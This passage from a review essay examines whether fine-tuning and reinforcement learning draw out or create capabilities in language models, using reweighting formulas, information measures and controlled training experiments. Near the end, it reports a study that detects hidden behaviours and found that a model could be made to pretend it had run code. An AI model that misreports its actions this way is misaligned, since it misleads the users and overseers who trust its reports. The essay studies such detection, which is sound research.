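In the last regime, *unsupported*, the base model gives the behaviour zero probability. A softmax never reaches zero, so this is best read as a limiting case. A random 40-character password that appears nowhere in the training data comes close to it. Neither method can produce such a target without new information.

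### Supervised fine-tuning as reweighting

Nothing in these regimes mentions a training method, and Li and Liu argue that neither method belongs to one side. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the distribution of its example answers, $p_{\text{demo}}$. They ask which reward would have led reinforcement learning to the same place, and the answer is

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

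Putting this into the formula for $q^*$ cancels $p_0$ and leaves $p_{\text{demo}}$. Supervised fine-tuning therefore also reweights the base model, with a reward that the examples define.

The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Shu and colleagues prove that supervised training can target exactly the reinforcement learning optimum. A developer samples answers from the reference model, scores them, weights each by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning. At $\beta=0.1$, a correct answer counts 22,000 times as much as a wrong one. In single runs with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics, their method raised accuracy from 87.7% to 90.7% in about 7 hours, while online reinforcement learning reached 90.0% in 45. One run of each is too few to rank the methods, but the results fit the claim that they can do the same job.

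However, because $p_0$ is never exactly zero, any model is a reweighting of the base model, even one that learned Finnish from nothing during fine-tuning. The size of the reweighting is therefore more informative. With a fixed reference model and a reward between 0 and 1, the optimum of reinforcement learning can't raise the odds of any answer by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations has no such limit. If a stronger model wrote out an answer that the base model gives once in a hundred million attempts, fine-tuning on it could in principle raise its probability to one half. Supervised fine-tuning would then have created a capability, despite its reputation for mere imitation.

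Li and Liu argue that reinforcement learning often beats supervised fine-tuning because its reward selects rare successes that the human-written examples lack. Experiments comparing the two methods would be fairer if supervised fine-tuning also used those successes.

### The budget decides the verdict

The choice of budget can reverse the conclusion about a model. In the middle row of the table, the base probability is one in 100,000, so a thousand attempts by the base model have about a 1% chance of including a correct answer, while a million are almost certain to include one. After training at $\beta=0.1$, the model succeeds 18% of the time. An evaluator who allows the base model a thousand attempts would call this creation, while one who allows a million would call it elicitation.

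Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, make the idea precise by fixing a threshold $\epsilon$ and calling a question accessible if the model's chance of success on it is above $\epsilon$. They prove that ideal reweighting never removes a question from the accessible set and can add some, by raising the probability of rare answers above the threshold. This is a problem for Li and Liu, who define elicitation as reweighting within the accessible support and creation as changing that support, because a single reweighting can do both. The distinction holds only if researchers state the threshold and report the probability of success before and after training.

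Those probabilities are hard to measure when they are small. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a base model fails 8,192 times in a row, one can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 0.037%. An answer with a probability just under that limit would rise to 89% under the reweighting at $\beta=0.1$. So even thousands of straight failures by the base model are compatible with plain elicitation.

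Yi Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, separates what a deployed system could do with unlimited computation, given its information and tools, from what it can do within a fixed budget. Suppose the right answer is "yes" exactly when two coin flips differ, and the system sees only one of the coins. It will be right half the time however long it reasons, unless it is shown the other coin. Liu also proves that a new system matches or beats an old one on every task at a given budget exactly when it can reproduce what the old one could do at that budget, if necessary by mixing its own strategies. An upgrade can therefore make more tasks possible with unlimited computation and still do worse on some tasks at the budget people actually use. The theorem is about deployment, not training, but it is another reason to state the budget in any claim about what a model can do.

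### Where real training departs from the formula

Developers adjust the parameters using a limited number of sampled answers instead of computing $q^*$. They also have to estimate the penalty, because nobody can sum over all possible answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that some common ways of estimating it push training in the wrong direction on average. The formula still gets the broad direction right in at least one realistic case. For GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training on checkable answers, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that if repeated updates settle, they do so at a higher success rate than the reference model's.

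Trained models depart from the reweighting formula. Wu and colleagues found that, at large sampling budgets, these models lost more solvable questions than they gained, which means that training had also made some correct answers less likely. Under the formula, every correct answer to a question gains by the same factor at the exact optimum, so pass@k could never fall.

Sampling imposes a limit separate from the penalty. Shu and colleagues drew eight answers per question in their grade-school mathematics runs. If the base model's probability of answering correctly is 0.001, a batch of eight contains a correct answer less than 1% of the time. If the probability is one in a hundred million, only about one batch in 12 million contains a correct answer, and until one does, training on that question has no success to reinforce. Reusing the stored answers doesn't help, because none of them is correct.

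Li and Liu accept the general objection that the details of optimisation matter. They respond by separating how an algorithm moves through parameter space from what it finally does to the distribution of answers. This is a reasonable way to organise the analysis, but the two questions become hard to separate when training runs for a long time.

### Small steps that add up

Shu and colleagues prove that training a model to the optimum $K$ times, using each result as the reference model for the next round, has the same effect as training once with $\beta$ divided by $K$. Two rounds at $\beta=0.1$ are equivalent to one at $0.05$, so the answer that starts with a probability of one in a hundred million rises to 0.02% after the first round and 83% after the second. ProRL, a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs that Wu and colleagues tested, does something similar by periodically resetting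 its reference model.

The first round is the difficult one because it needs about 100 million samples to find a single correct answer, while the second needs about 4,500. This is unavoidable if each question is treated separately, as in the formula. But a network uses the same parameters for every question, so learning to answer an easy question can raise its chance of answering a harder one correctly.

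*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network has to apply a list of operations in order and report the final state, and it is rewarded only if that state is right. It can already carry out any single operation but has to learn to chain them. Training with this reward works on short chains. Beyond a critical length, a network that is still close to guessing gets almost no signal from the reward, although supervised fine-tuning that shows the intermediate states can still teach it.

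Training on chains of different lengths changes the result. If each length in the training set is at most a modest multiple of the one before, success on shorter chains makes slightly longer ones learnable, and the network progresses steadily to the longest. If the gaps between lengths are large, the network makes no progress for a long time and then improves suddenly, which is a form of emergence. This doesn't contradict Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, whose model has no shorter problems to learn from because every answer has the same length. Compounding also appears in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study in which a model kept discovering new shortcuts and by the end mostly reused ones it had found earlier.

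Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can take part in creating capabilities, but they credit whatever it works alongside, such as search, interaction with an environment or new information, and not the reward alone. The chains of operations are a difficult case for this view. Training there uses no search, tools or checking of individual steps, and each update only adjusts the probabilities of answers the network has sampled. Yet the network learns to solve problems that were far out of its reach at the start. One could count the set of problems, graded by difficulty, as the missing ingredient, and a result from Huang and colleagues gives this some support. When they trained a model to multiply numbers and left out the intermediate lengths, it went for long periods without learning the longer multiplications, and in some cases never learned them.

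## Measuring how much information fine-tuning adds

The chance that a base model gives a rare correct answer is often too small to measure. Some researchers therefore measure how much information they have to add to a model before it does a task well. If a few hundred bits are enough, the model presumably already had most of what the task requires. If it takes gigabytes, fine-tuning has probably taught the model something.

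### A hypothesis without numbers

The starting point is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023) after turning a base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 examples. In their version, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". "Alignment" here means adapting a model to its job and has little to do with safety.

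*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for the hypothesis into three kinds. A few examples can adapt a model, as in *LIMA*, and so can training a few parameters, often under 1% of the total. Sometimes a prompt is enough. Lin and colleagues (2024) wrote one that gets a base model to follow instructions without any training.

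Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx replied in 2024 that if the model already had the capability, its scores should level off after a small amount of fine-tuning. On many tasks, they keep rising as the fine-tuning data grows. Nathan Lambert, who otherwise favours the elicitation view, makes the same objection. Chen, Perin and others (2025) trained only a model's output layer, found that this was not enough for mathematical reasoning, and concluded that such reasoning isn't superficial.

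These results don't really contradict *LIMA*. A thousand examples might take a model from 10% to 70% on some test, and a million more might take it to 80%. Defenders of the hypothesis would point to the first gain and critics to the second. The original wording doesn't specify how well the model has to perform or how much training counts as little, so it can't determine which side is right.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

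Vergara-Browne and colleagues add the missing numbers. They describe a task $T$ by its possible inputs, how often each one comes up, and a rule for scoring answers. The *task complexity* at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest computer program whose average score is at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P): \mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}.$$

A program that solves school word problems from scratch has to contain a good deal of English and arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. Now let the program read the weights $\theta$ of a trained model for free:

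$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P): \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

With access to the model, the program may need only a few worked examples and some code to run the model. The difference $C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is the information that the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, the complexity is high without the model and low with it. The critics' finding fits this version, because a higher score may need a longer program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to define "low", so they plot the whole trade-off between program length and score.

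No general procedure can find the shortest program, but the length of any working program is an upper bound on the complexity. The programs used for these bounds are Python scripts with attached data, and standard software libraries don't count towards the length. Some scripts contain a compressed prompt. Others contain compressed training examples, which the script unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra trained weights that usually take up 16 bits each.

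The model itself compresses the text, encoding a piece to which it gives probability $p$ in $-\log_2 p$ bits. An example solution with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits, however many words it has. Examples that resemble what the model would have written anyway therefore need few bits. Only the finished program counts towards the length, not the work of finding it, and this matters a great deal for what we can conclude from a short program.

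### From bytes to gigabytes

Before adaptation, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The adaptation scripts take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits without data, so at most about 2,300 of the 4,358 bits can describe the task. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

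A longer program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a typical ImageNet photograph, raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy on the word problems to 78.4%. The last six points took nearly 300 times as many bits as the whole first program, and much longer programs hardly improved on that score. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium ones and adapters among the longest. Training only the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, so its failure is little evidence of how much a model needs to learn to reason.

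Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared versions of the same model from different stages of training. With random weights, no program they tried got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, which took a program of about $5\times10^6$ bits (some 600 kilobytes). After post-training, increasing program size beyond $10^4$ bits (just over a kilobyte) made little difference to the score. They conclude that pretraining makes good performance accessible and that post-training reduces the program size needed to reach it.

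Their conclusion about post-training is weaker than it looks, as they partly acknowledge. The post-training data for these models included the training sets for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test they used, so the models needed little further information to do well. Even with clean data, whatever post-training put into the weights would become part of $\theta$ and add nothing to the program length. If post-training had taught the model arithmetic from nothing, the program length would have fallen in the same way. The relevant figure for the hypothesis is the pretrained model's 600 kilobytes, which is small next to the 23.7 terabytes of text in Olmo3-7B's pretraining.

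Even that figure is only an upper bound, and some of these bounds are very loose. Pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of $5\times10^{10}$ bits, about 6 gigabytes. That is almost exactly the space needed to store 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program is essentially a complete copy of a fine-tuned model. But the dataset for this task is only about $3\times10^7$ bits, so a program that contained the data and repeated the training exactly should produce the same model at less than a thousandth of the length. A large measured complexity may therefore mean only that nobody has found a shorter program yet, which makes it poor evidence that a capability was missing.

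Showing that a model contains much information about a task also requires measuring the task's complexity without the model. Nobody has done this for word problems, and nobody knows how to find good short programs that solve them from scratch. The failure with random weights is suggestive, but it shows only that the same adaptation methods don't work there.

### Bits absorbed during training

One can also follow an ordinary training run and record how quickly the model gets better at predicting the data, instead of looking for a short program. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using the model's predictions as a code, so that an answer with probability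 $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. After each answer, both train their copies of the model on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical. If the model is learning, later answers take fewer bits to send.

Let $\ell_i$ be the cost of answer $i$ just before the model trains on it, and let $L_{\text{test}}$ be the average cost of a new answer once all training has finished. The *excess description length* of $n$ examples is

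$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

Suppose Alice sends four answers using 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, for a total of 4.0 bits, and each new answer still takes 0.4 bits with the finished model. Four new answers from the same source would take $4\times0.4=1.6$ bits. The excess of 2.4 bits is the part of the data that training moved into the model and that helps with questions it hasn't seen.

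A developer can calculate the quantity from the losses on the first pass through the data and a score on held-out examples. But it depends on both the model and the training procedure. If a lower learning rate had given first-pass losses of 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2 bits on the four answers, and further passes through the same data had then reduced the test loss to the same 0.4 bits, the excess would be $6.5-1.6=4.9$ bits. The data and the final performance would be the same as before, but the model would seem to have absorbed twice as much information. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real difference in how efficiently the two procedures learn, and advise using the same procedure when comparing models or tasks.

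### Noise, decisive examples and formatting

The paper uses some very simple cases to show what the measure picks up. In one, the labels are coin flips. Each label takes 1 bit to send, and the finished model still needs 1 bit for each new one, so the excess for 100 labels is $100-100=0$ bits. The model may memorise every label, but that doesn't help it predict the next flip. If memorising makes it overconfident, it does worse than chance on new flips, and the excess can be negative.

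A yes-or-no label can carry at most 1 bit on average, but a single surprising label can carry more. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and for a particular question one rule gives the answer "yes" while the other seven give "no". If the answer turns out to be "yes", the model had given it a probability of 1/8, so encoding it takes 3 bits. Only one rule now fits. If that rule always determines the answer, later answers take no bits to encode, and the excess is 3 bits. The complexity of the rules doesn't change this number. Choosing one of eight equally likely skills takes 3 bits even if each skill took a trillion words of pretraining to acquire.

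In Donoway and colleagues' picture of elicitation, the model has several ways of responding, and the examples identify the right one. As the dataset grows, the number of bits the model absorbs per example falls from the start, because later examples only repeat what the early ones established.

Learning something new can follow a different curve. Donoway and colleagues consider a task made up of many separate concepts, each worth 1 bit per question once the model has seen an example of it. With 100 concepts, their formula gives about 0.05 bits per example for a dataset of 10 examples, 0.30 for 179 and 0.10 for 1,000. The number rises at first because each example becomes more useful as later examples fill in the other concepts. It falls once nearly all the concepts are familiar. They therefore treat a rise followed by a fall as a sign of teaching and a steady fall as a sign of elicitation.

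Formatting can distort the measurement. Suppose every answer must start with a fixed phrase, which the model learns from the first five examples by absorbing 10 bits in total, while the subject itself would take thousands of examples to learn. The average is 2 bits per example over 5 examples and 0.2 over 50. The falling curve looks like elicitation, although the model has learned only how to begin its answers. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the words that contain the answer. A small dataset could still mislead anyone who stops before the curve starts to rise.

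They also preview experiments on models from several families. In the most persuasive one, they change what the model knows but keep the task the same. After they taught a model multiplication in ordinary operator notation, a related task that had previously shown signs of teaching showed signs of elicitation instead, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance when the model already has the capability.

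### Reasoning gains from thirteen numbers

Another approach is to limit how many parameters training may change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and others measured how much of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closes. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. If the pretrained model scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, closing 50% of the gap would mean a score of 50%, and closing 95% would mean 77%. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed follows a logistic curve, an S-shape with no obvious break where elicitation might end and teaching begin. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes and 10,000 take up 20 kilobytes, the same range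 as many of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went lower still. They start from LoRA, a common way of making adapters, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a small trainable correction. Their version, TinyLoRA, uses

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and capture its strongest directions. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, and many layers can share the same ones, so changing one number shifts many weights at once.

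Training 13 such numbers (26 bytes, or 208 bits) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. The size of that gain depends on the set-up. In another comparison, where the scores without training come from a different research group, the same model rises from 88.2% to 91.8%. The results across six mathematics tests, most of them harder, are more convincing. The average rises from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters are trained. Training 13 numbers therefore gives about two thirds of the improvement that full training does.

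The number of parameters needed depends heavily on the training method, as well as on the model and the task. With 13 trained parameters, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions got the same model to only 83% on GSM8K, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions contain many irrelevant details, such as their wording, which take up the limited capacity of a tiny update. A reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit of information, but that bit is relevant to the task.

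Morris and colleagues suggest that so few numbers can be enough because the knowledge is already in the model and training changes only the style, perhaps by making answers longer. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show when the model acquired the knowledge. The Instruct models had already been through post-training, which may have supplied some of the knowledge that training the 13 numbers brings out. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to do equally well, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All their results are also in mathematics, where long answers are known to help.

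### Whether a few bits prove that the capability was there

The size of an update limits how much information it can add. A 208-bit update can select among at most $2^{208}$ versions of a model. Although that is an enormous number, 208 bits can't hold the answers to even 30 problems at 7 bits each. If such an update improves answers to hundreds of new problems, nearly all the information behind those answers must have come from somewhere else, most likely the original model. For tasks that depend on a large body of knowledge, such as translation, this is strong evidence that the model had the knowledge before fine-tuning.

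The argument is much weaker when the missing piece is small. A model can't produce a random 40-character password unless someone supplies it, but the password takes only about 260 bits to write down, so a 4,358-bit program could hold several. Similarly, a model might know most of the chemistry for making a toxic compound but lack one step, which a sentence of perhaps a hundred bits could supply. By the information measure, the model was close to having the capability, but it might never have found the missing step by itself.

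Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) give a real example of this difference in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They fine-tuned base models on labels that the models had produced themselves, using a search procedure to look for labels that didn't contradict each other and that the model could each predict from all the others. On two tasks, judging whether solutions to word problems were correct and whether answers to trick questions were true, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. Since the procedure used no correct labels, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones must have come from the models. This is better evidence of a latent capability than showing that fine-tuning added only a small number of bits.

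They then designed a task to defeat the method. The models had to judge which of two poems was better, and the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. The rule takes only a few words to state, and the model can surely spot the word "sun", but nothing inside it could indicate that the researchers preferred poems with that word. Those few bits of information had to come from outside. Here the missing information concerned what people wanted, but a fact can also be easy to add with a short message and impossible to find inside the model.

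Program length also ignores computing time. The rules of chess and a procedure for learning by self-play fit into a fairly short program. Given enough time, that program could become a superb player, starting with no games or strategy. Chess mastery therefore has low task complexity even without a pretrained model. Short programs can also gain skill through computation, on a smaller scale, in the experiments of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, because some of their programs fine-tune the model as they run.

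An update's small size also doesn't show how hard it was to find. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set. Those 90,000 attempts provided up to 90,000 bits of feedback for finding 208 bits of parameters. The search was still cheap by the field's standards. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) spent an estimated $9 on training and evaluating their best small reasoning model, which they trained using adapters and reinforcement learning. But on a task where the model almost never produces a correct answer, a 208-bit solution could exist and training would not find it.

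Converting bits into attempts connects these measures with accessible support. A model with an even chance of getting each step of a 20-step proof right needs about a million ($2^{20}$) unaided attempts, but only twenty one-bit hints. Sampling $N$ answers and having a checker pick out the right one supplies up to $\log_2 N$ bits per question, so a thousand attempts supply up to about 10 bits. Hints for one proof don't help with the next, but a small update to the parameters can help with every question. When a 208-bit update does that, the model probably already had a general ability that it wasn't using, or was using unreliably.

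### Where a threshold could lie

Donoway and colleagues report numbers that could serve as a threshold. They look for the point at which an adapter has to absorb so much information that it performs worse than full fine-tuning. This happens at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, and at 1 bit or more for teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and a million or more for teaching. The gap is wide enough to be useful, and the multiplication experiment suggests that it reflects what the model had already learned. But Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical basis for these values is an open question, and their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

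A threshold relative to known cases may be more realistic than a fixed number of bits. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to dispositions. They fine-tune a random fraction of an adapter's parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour and compare the result with training the whole adapter. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pretend to have run code, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the full effect for the pretence and none for the other two behaviours. The model learned nothing with too few parameters and everything with all of them, so the difference appeared only at intermediate fractions and only by comparison with the other two behaviours. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the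 method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

Their results also suggest that fine-tuning can need many parameters even when the model already has the underlying ability. Fine-tuning another model, Gemma3-27b-it, to express distress needed only 5% of the parameters, and the model was already known to do this in long conversations. Getting it to answer English questions in Greek needed at least 25%. Gemma can presumably write Greek when asked, but it didn't do so unprompted, and changing a default like this can take more training than bringing out a behaviour that the model already tends towards.

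For capabilities, the natural version of this test would compare the task being tested with one the model is known to have learned and one it is known to lack, using the same training method and a similar amount of computing for all three. If the tested task required about as much added information as the learned one, that would be good evidence of elicitation. Choosing the comparisons is the hard part, because outsiders seldom know what a released model has learned, and the task it lacks would have to be about as complicated as the one being tested.

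Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using task complexity to judge the release of model weights. They reason that if a model contains little information about a dangerous task, publishing it doesn't make the task much easier. This is the right comparison, since what matters is how much work the model saves an attacker. But it doesn't account for which information the model lacks or who already has it. For example, a chemist could need only a minute to write the sentence that completes a synthesis, while a novice with the same model and far more computing power might never find it.

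## Experiments that train small models through every stage

When a released model starts solving long puzzles after reinforcement learning, it may have learned the method during that training. Or the pretraining data may have contained thousands of worked puzzles, and reinforcement learning made a method the model had already learned more reliable. Nobody can tell which without knowing what the pretraining data contained. Publishing the data helps only partly, because a search through trillions of tokens can easily miss a reworded puzzle, and because one finished model doesn't show what would have happened with other data.

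To find that out, researchers have to pretrain the model again with one thing changed. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) calls this a controlled pretraining experiment and gives the cost of computing as the main obstacle. Researchers who follow models from pretraining through reinforcement learning have therefore mostly used small models trained on one narrow subject.

### Arithmetic problems of known length

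Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated a corpus of arithmetic word problems. Their program draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow points from one quantity to another that depends on it. It then fills in numbers and words. The same graph can become a problem about animals in a zoo, schools in a city or films at a festival. The number of operations in the graph sets the difficulty.

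One of their problems, slightly simplified, goes like this. Westhaven has 3 high schools, 3 elementary schools and 2 medical schools, which makes 8 schools. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools of all kinds, and Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford, which makes 16. Evervale has 22 schools altogether, with two more elementary schools than high schools. If it has $x$ high schools, then $x+(x+2)+16=22$, so $x=2$.

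A program compares every step of the model's written solution with the graph and accepts the solution only if all the steps and the final answer are right. An answer of 2 doesn't count if any step is wrong, which keeps lucky guesses from inflating pass@128.

The model has 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, along with their solutions. After pretraining, its pass@128 was close to 100% on problems of that length. It could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems, starting from the same base model each time and changing only the difficulty. The four problem sets had up to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, and 17 to 20.

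On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever set the model trained on. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as sharpening an existing ability. That is probably right, but pass@128 had almost no room to rise, so the test could hardly have shown otherwise.

The results on longer problems are more informative. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were absent from every stage of training. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. The paper prints this as "+42%", but its appendix gives similar gains in points, and a relative rise of 42% from almost zero would be trivial. *Reproduction logbook*, which audited the released tables without retraining, gives a pass@128 of 42.8% on the longest problems after training with an ordinary reward,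 which is consistent with a gain in percentage points.

When the model trained on the easiest or hardest sets, its reward soon stopped rising. Training worked better on problems between these extremes, which the model usually fails on one attempt but sometimes solves when given many. Zhang and colleagues call these problems the model's *edge of competence*. They recommend choosing training problems from this range and repeating the selection as the model improves.

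The edge matters because training can reinforce only the successes it samples. Six attempts at each of 200,000 problems would produce about 12,000 successes at a success rate of 1%, but only about one at a rate of one in a million. The penalty for drifting from the base model hardly limited these runs, because at their setting of $\beta=0.001$ the reweighting formula would let the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$.

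Zhang and colleagues think the edge of competence can also explain why studies of released reasoning models disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds anything. On this view, the studies that found no gain tested mathematics and code that pretraining had already covered. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without those models' pretraining data.

### Following one problem through the stages

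Suppose the schools problem had more towns and needed 16 operations. The pretraining corpus contains every kind of step the problem requires, but no chain of more than 10 operations. To use invented numbers, the base model solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, so its pass@128 is about 0.1%. After training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, a copy of the model solves it on 0.4% of attempts, which raises pass@128 to 40%.

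The difference between the two models is the effect of that reinforcement learning on that base model. Longer training of any kind might have had the same effect, so researchers next train another copy on the same number of practice problems, none with more than 10 operations. If its pass@128 stays near 0.1%, the gain came from the difficulty of the problems. Finally, researchers can repeat the pretraining with fewer long problems and apply the same reinforcement learning to the new base model. If the gain disappears, it also depended on the long problems in pretraining. Researchers cannot make this last comparison with a released model.

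The example also shows that a large gain in pass@128 can mean little to a user, since the model succeeds on only 0.4% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues call a rise in pass@128 a true capability gain, but if a capability is something the model does reliably, this model doesn't have it yet. Whether a model counts as having gained a capability also depends on the number of attempts allowed, and 128 is a small number.

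*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* studies a transformer pretrained to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time. The model was then rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for reducing a string to a particular symbol. Before this stage, it solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, so its average chance of success per attempt was very probably below 0.01%. Afterward, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge several rules into one step.

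This is stronger evidence that training created a new capability. However, the problems were hard because even the shortest step-by-step solution didn't fit into the 256 tokens the model could write. The training clearly gave the model the ability to solve them briefly, but the base model might already have been able to solve some of them step by step with more room.

### Carrying a skill into a new setting

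Zhang and colleagues also kept the reinforcement learning the same and varied the pretraining. Most of the pretraining problems were about zoos and had 2 to 20 operations. The rest were about schools and had only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used zoo and school problems equally, at every length. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model failed to transfer its skill to them. At 1%, it learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. Its correct solutions to short school problems mostly copied the structure of zoo problems, while its solutions to longer ones more often had a different structure.

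The experiment doesn't establish 1% as a general threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, and 1% of this corpus is 100 million tokens. The content of the problems also matters. In a different experiment, school problems again made up only 0.1% of pretraining but covered all lengths, and the model's skill transferred to them substantially even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

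When the school problems were all short, exposure to them during pretraining wasn't enough by itself. The model made little progress on longer school problems when the short ones made up 1% of the pretraining data and at most 1% of the reinforcement learning data. Increasing the short problems to 10% of the reinforcement learning data raised pass@128 by more than 76 points.

### Adding a stage in the middle

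Mid-training can cover the same kinds of problems that reinforcement learning uses later. To compare the two stages fairly, Zhang and colleagues converted the compute used in reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. Six attempts at one problem take about as much compute as mid-training on 20,000 tokens. They then divided a fixed amount of compute between the two stages in different proportions, using mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations in both.

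Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Spending 80% of the training budget on mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on the longer ones. With budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on the longest problems. Mid-training may therefore have helped the model improve sooner without extending what it could eventually solve.

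A mid-training gain could come from having a separate stage, from the data used in it or from the extra training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* controls for extra training with a model that continues ordinary pretraining for the same number of tokens. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of the data from that of the stage. All its models use the same fixed set of worked solutions, but some train on it in a separate mid-training stage, while others train on it as part of pretraining or reinforcement learning.

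Mid-training has also helped on real mathematics tests. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports an average pass@64 of 44.2% for reinforcement learning alone and up to 48.1% when mid-training came first. This result shows that the extra stage was useful, but it can't show whether mid-training supplied something new unless researchers also control the original pretraining.

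### Chess from first game to last puzzle

Generated word problems are an odd substitute for human text. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used chess, which has both huge records of human play and engines that can judge any move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of online games, after removing every game that contained a position from the puzzles used for later training or for testing.

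The researchers next fine-tuned the models on written-out reasoning, in the form of lists of possible continuations followed by the best one. In reinforcement learning, a model earned a reward only if it found every move in a puzzle's solution. A 200-million-parameter model supplied the fine-tuning continuations for models of every size, so for the smaller ones this stage was a kind of distillation and may have added new ability before reinforcement learning began. This makes it harder to tell which stage produced an ability.

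Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a model's loss on unseen human games, measured after pretraining, predicted its puzzle score at the end. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93 in strength after a little reinforcement learning and 0.99 after a lot. Shen and colleagues summarise the pattern as

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}).$$

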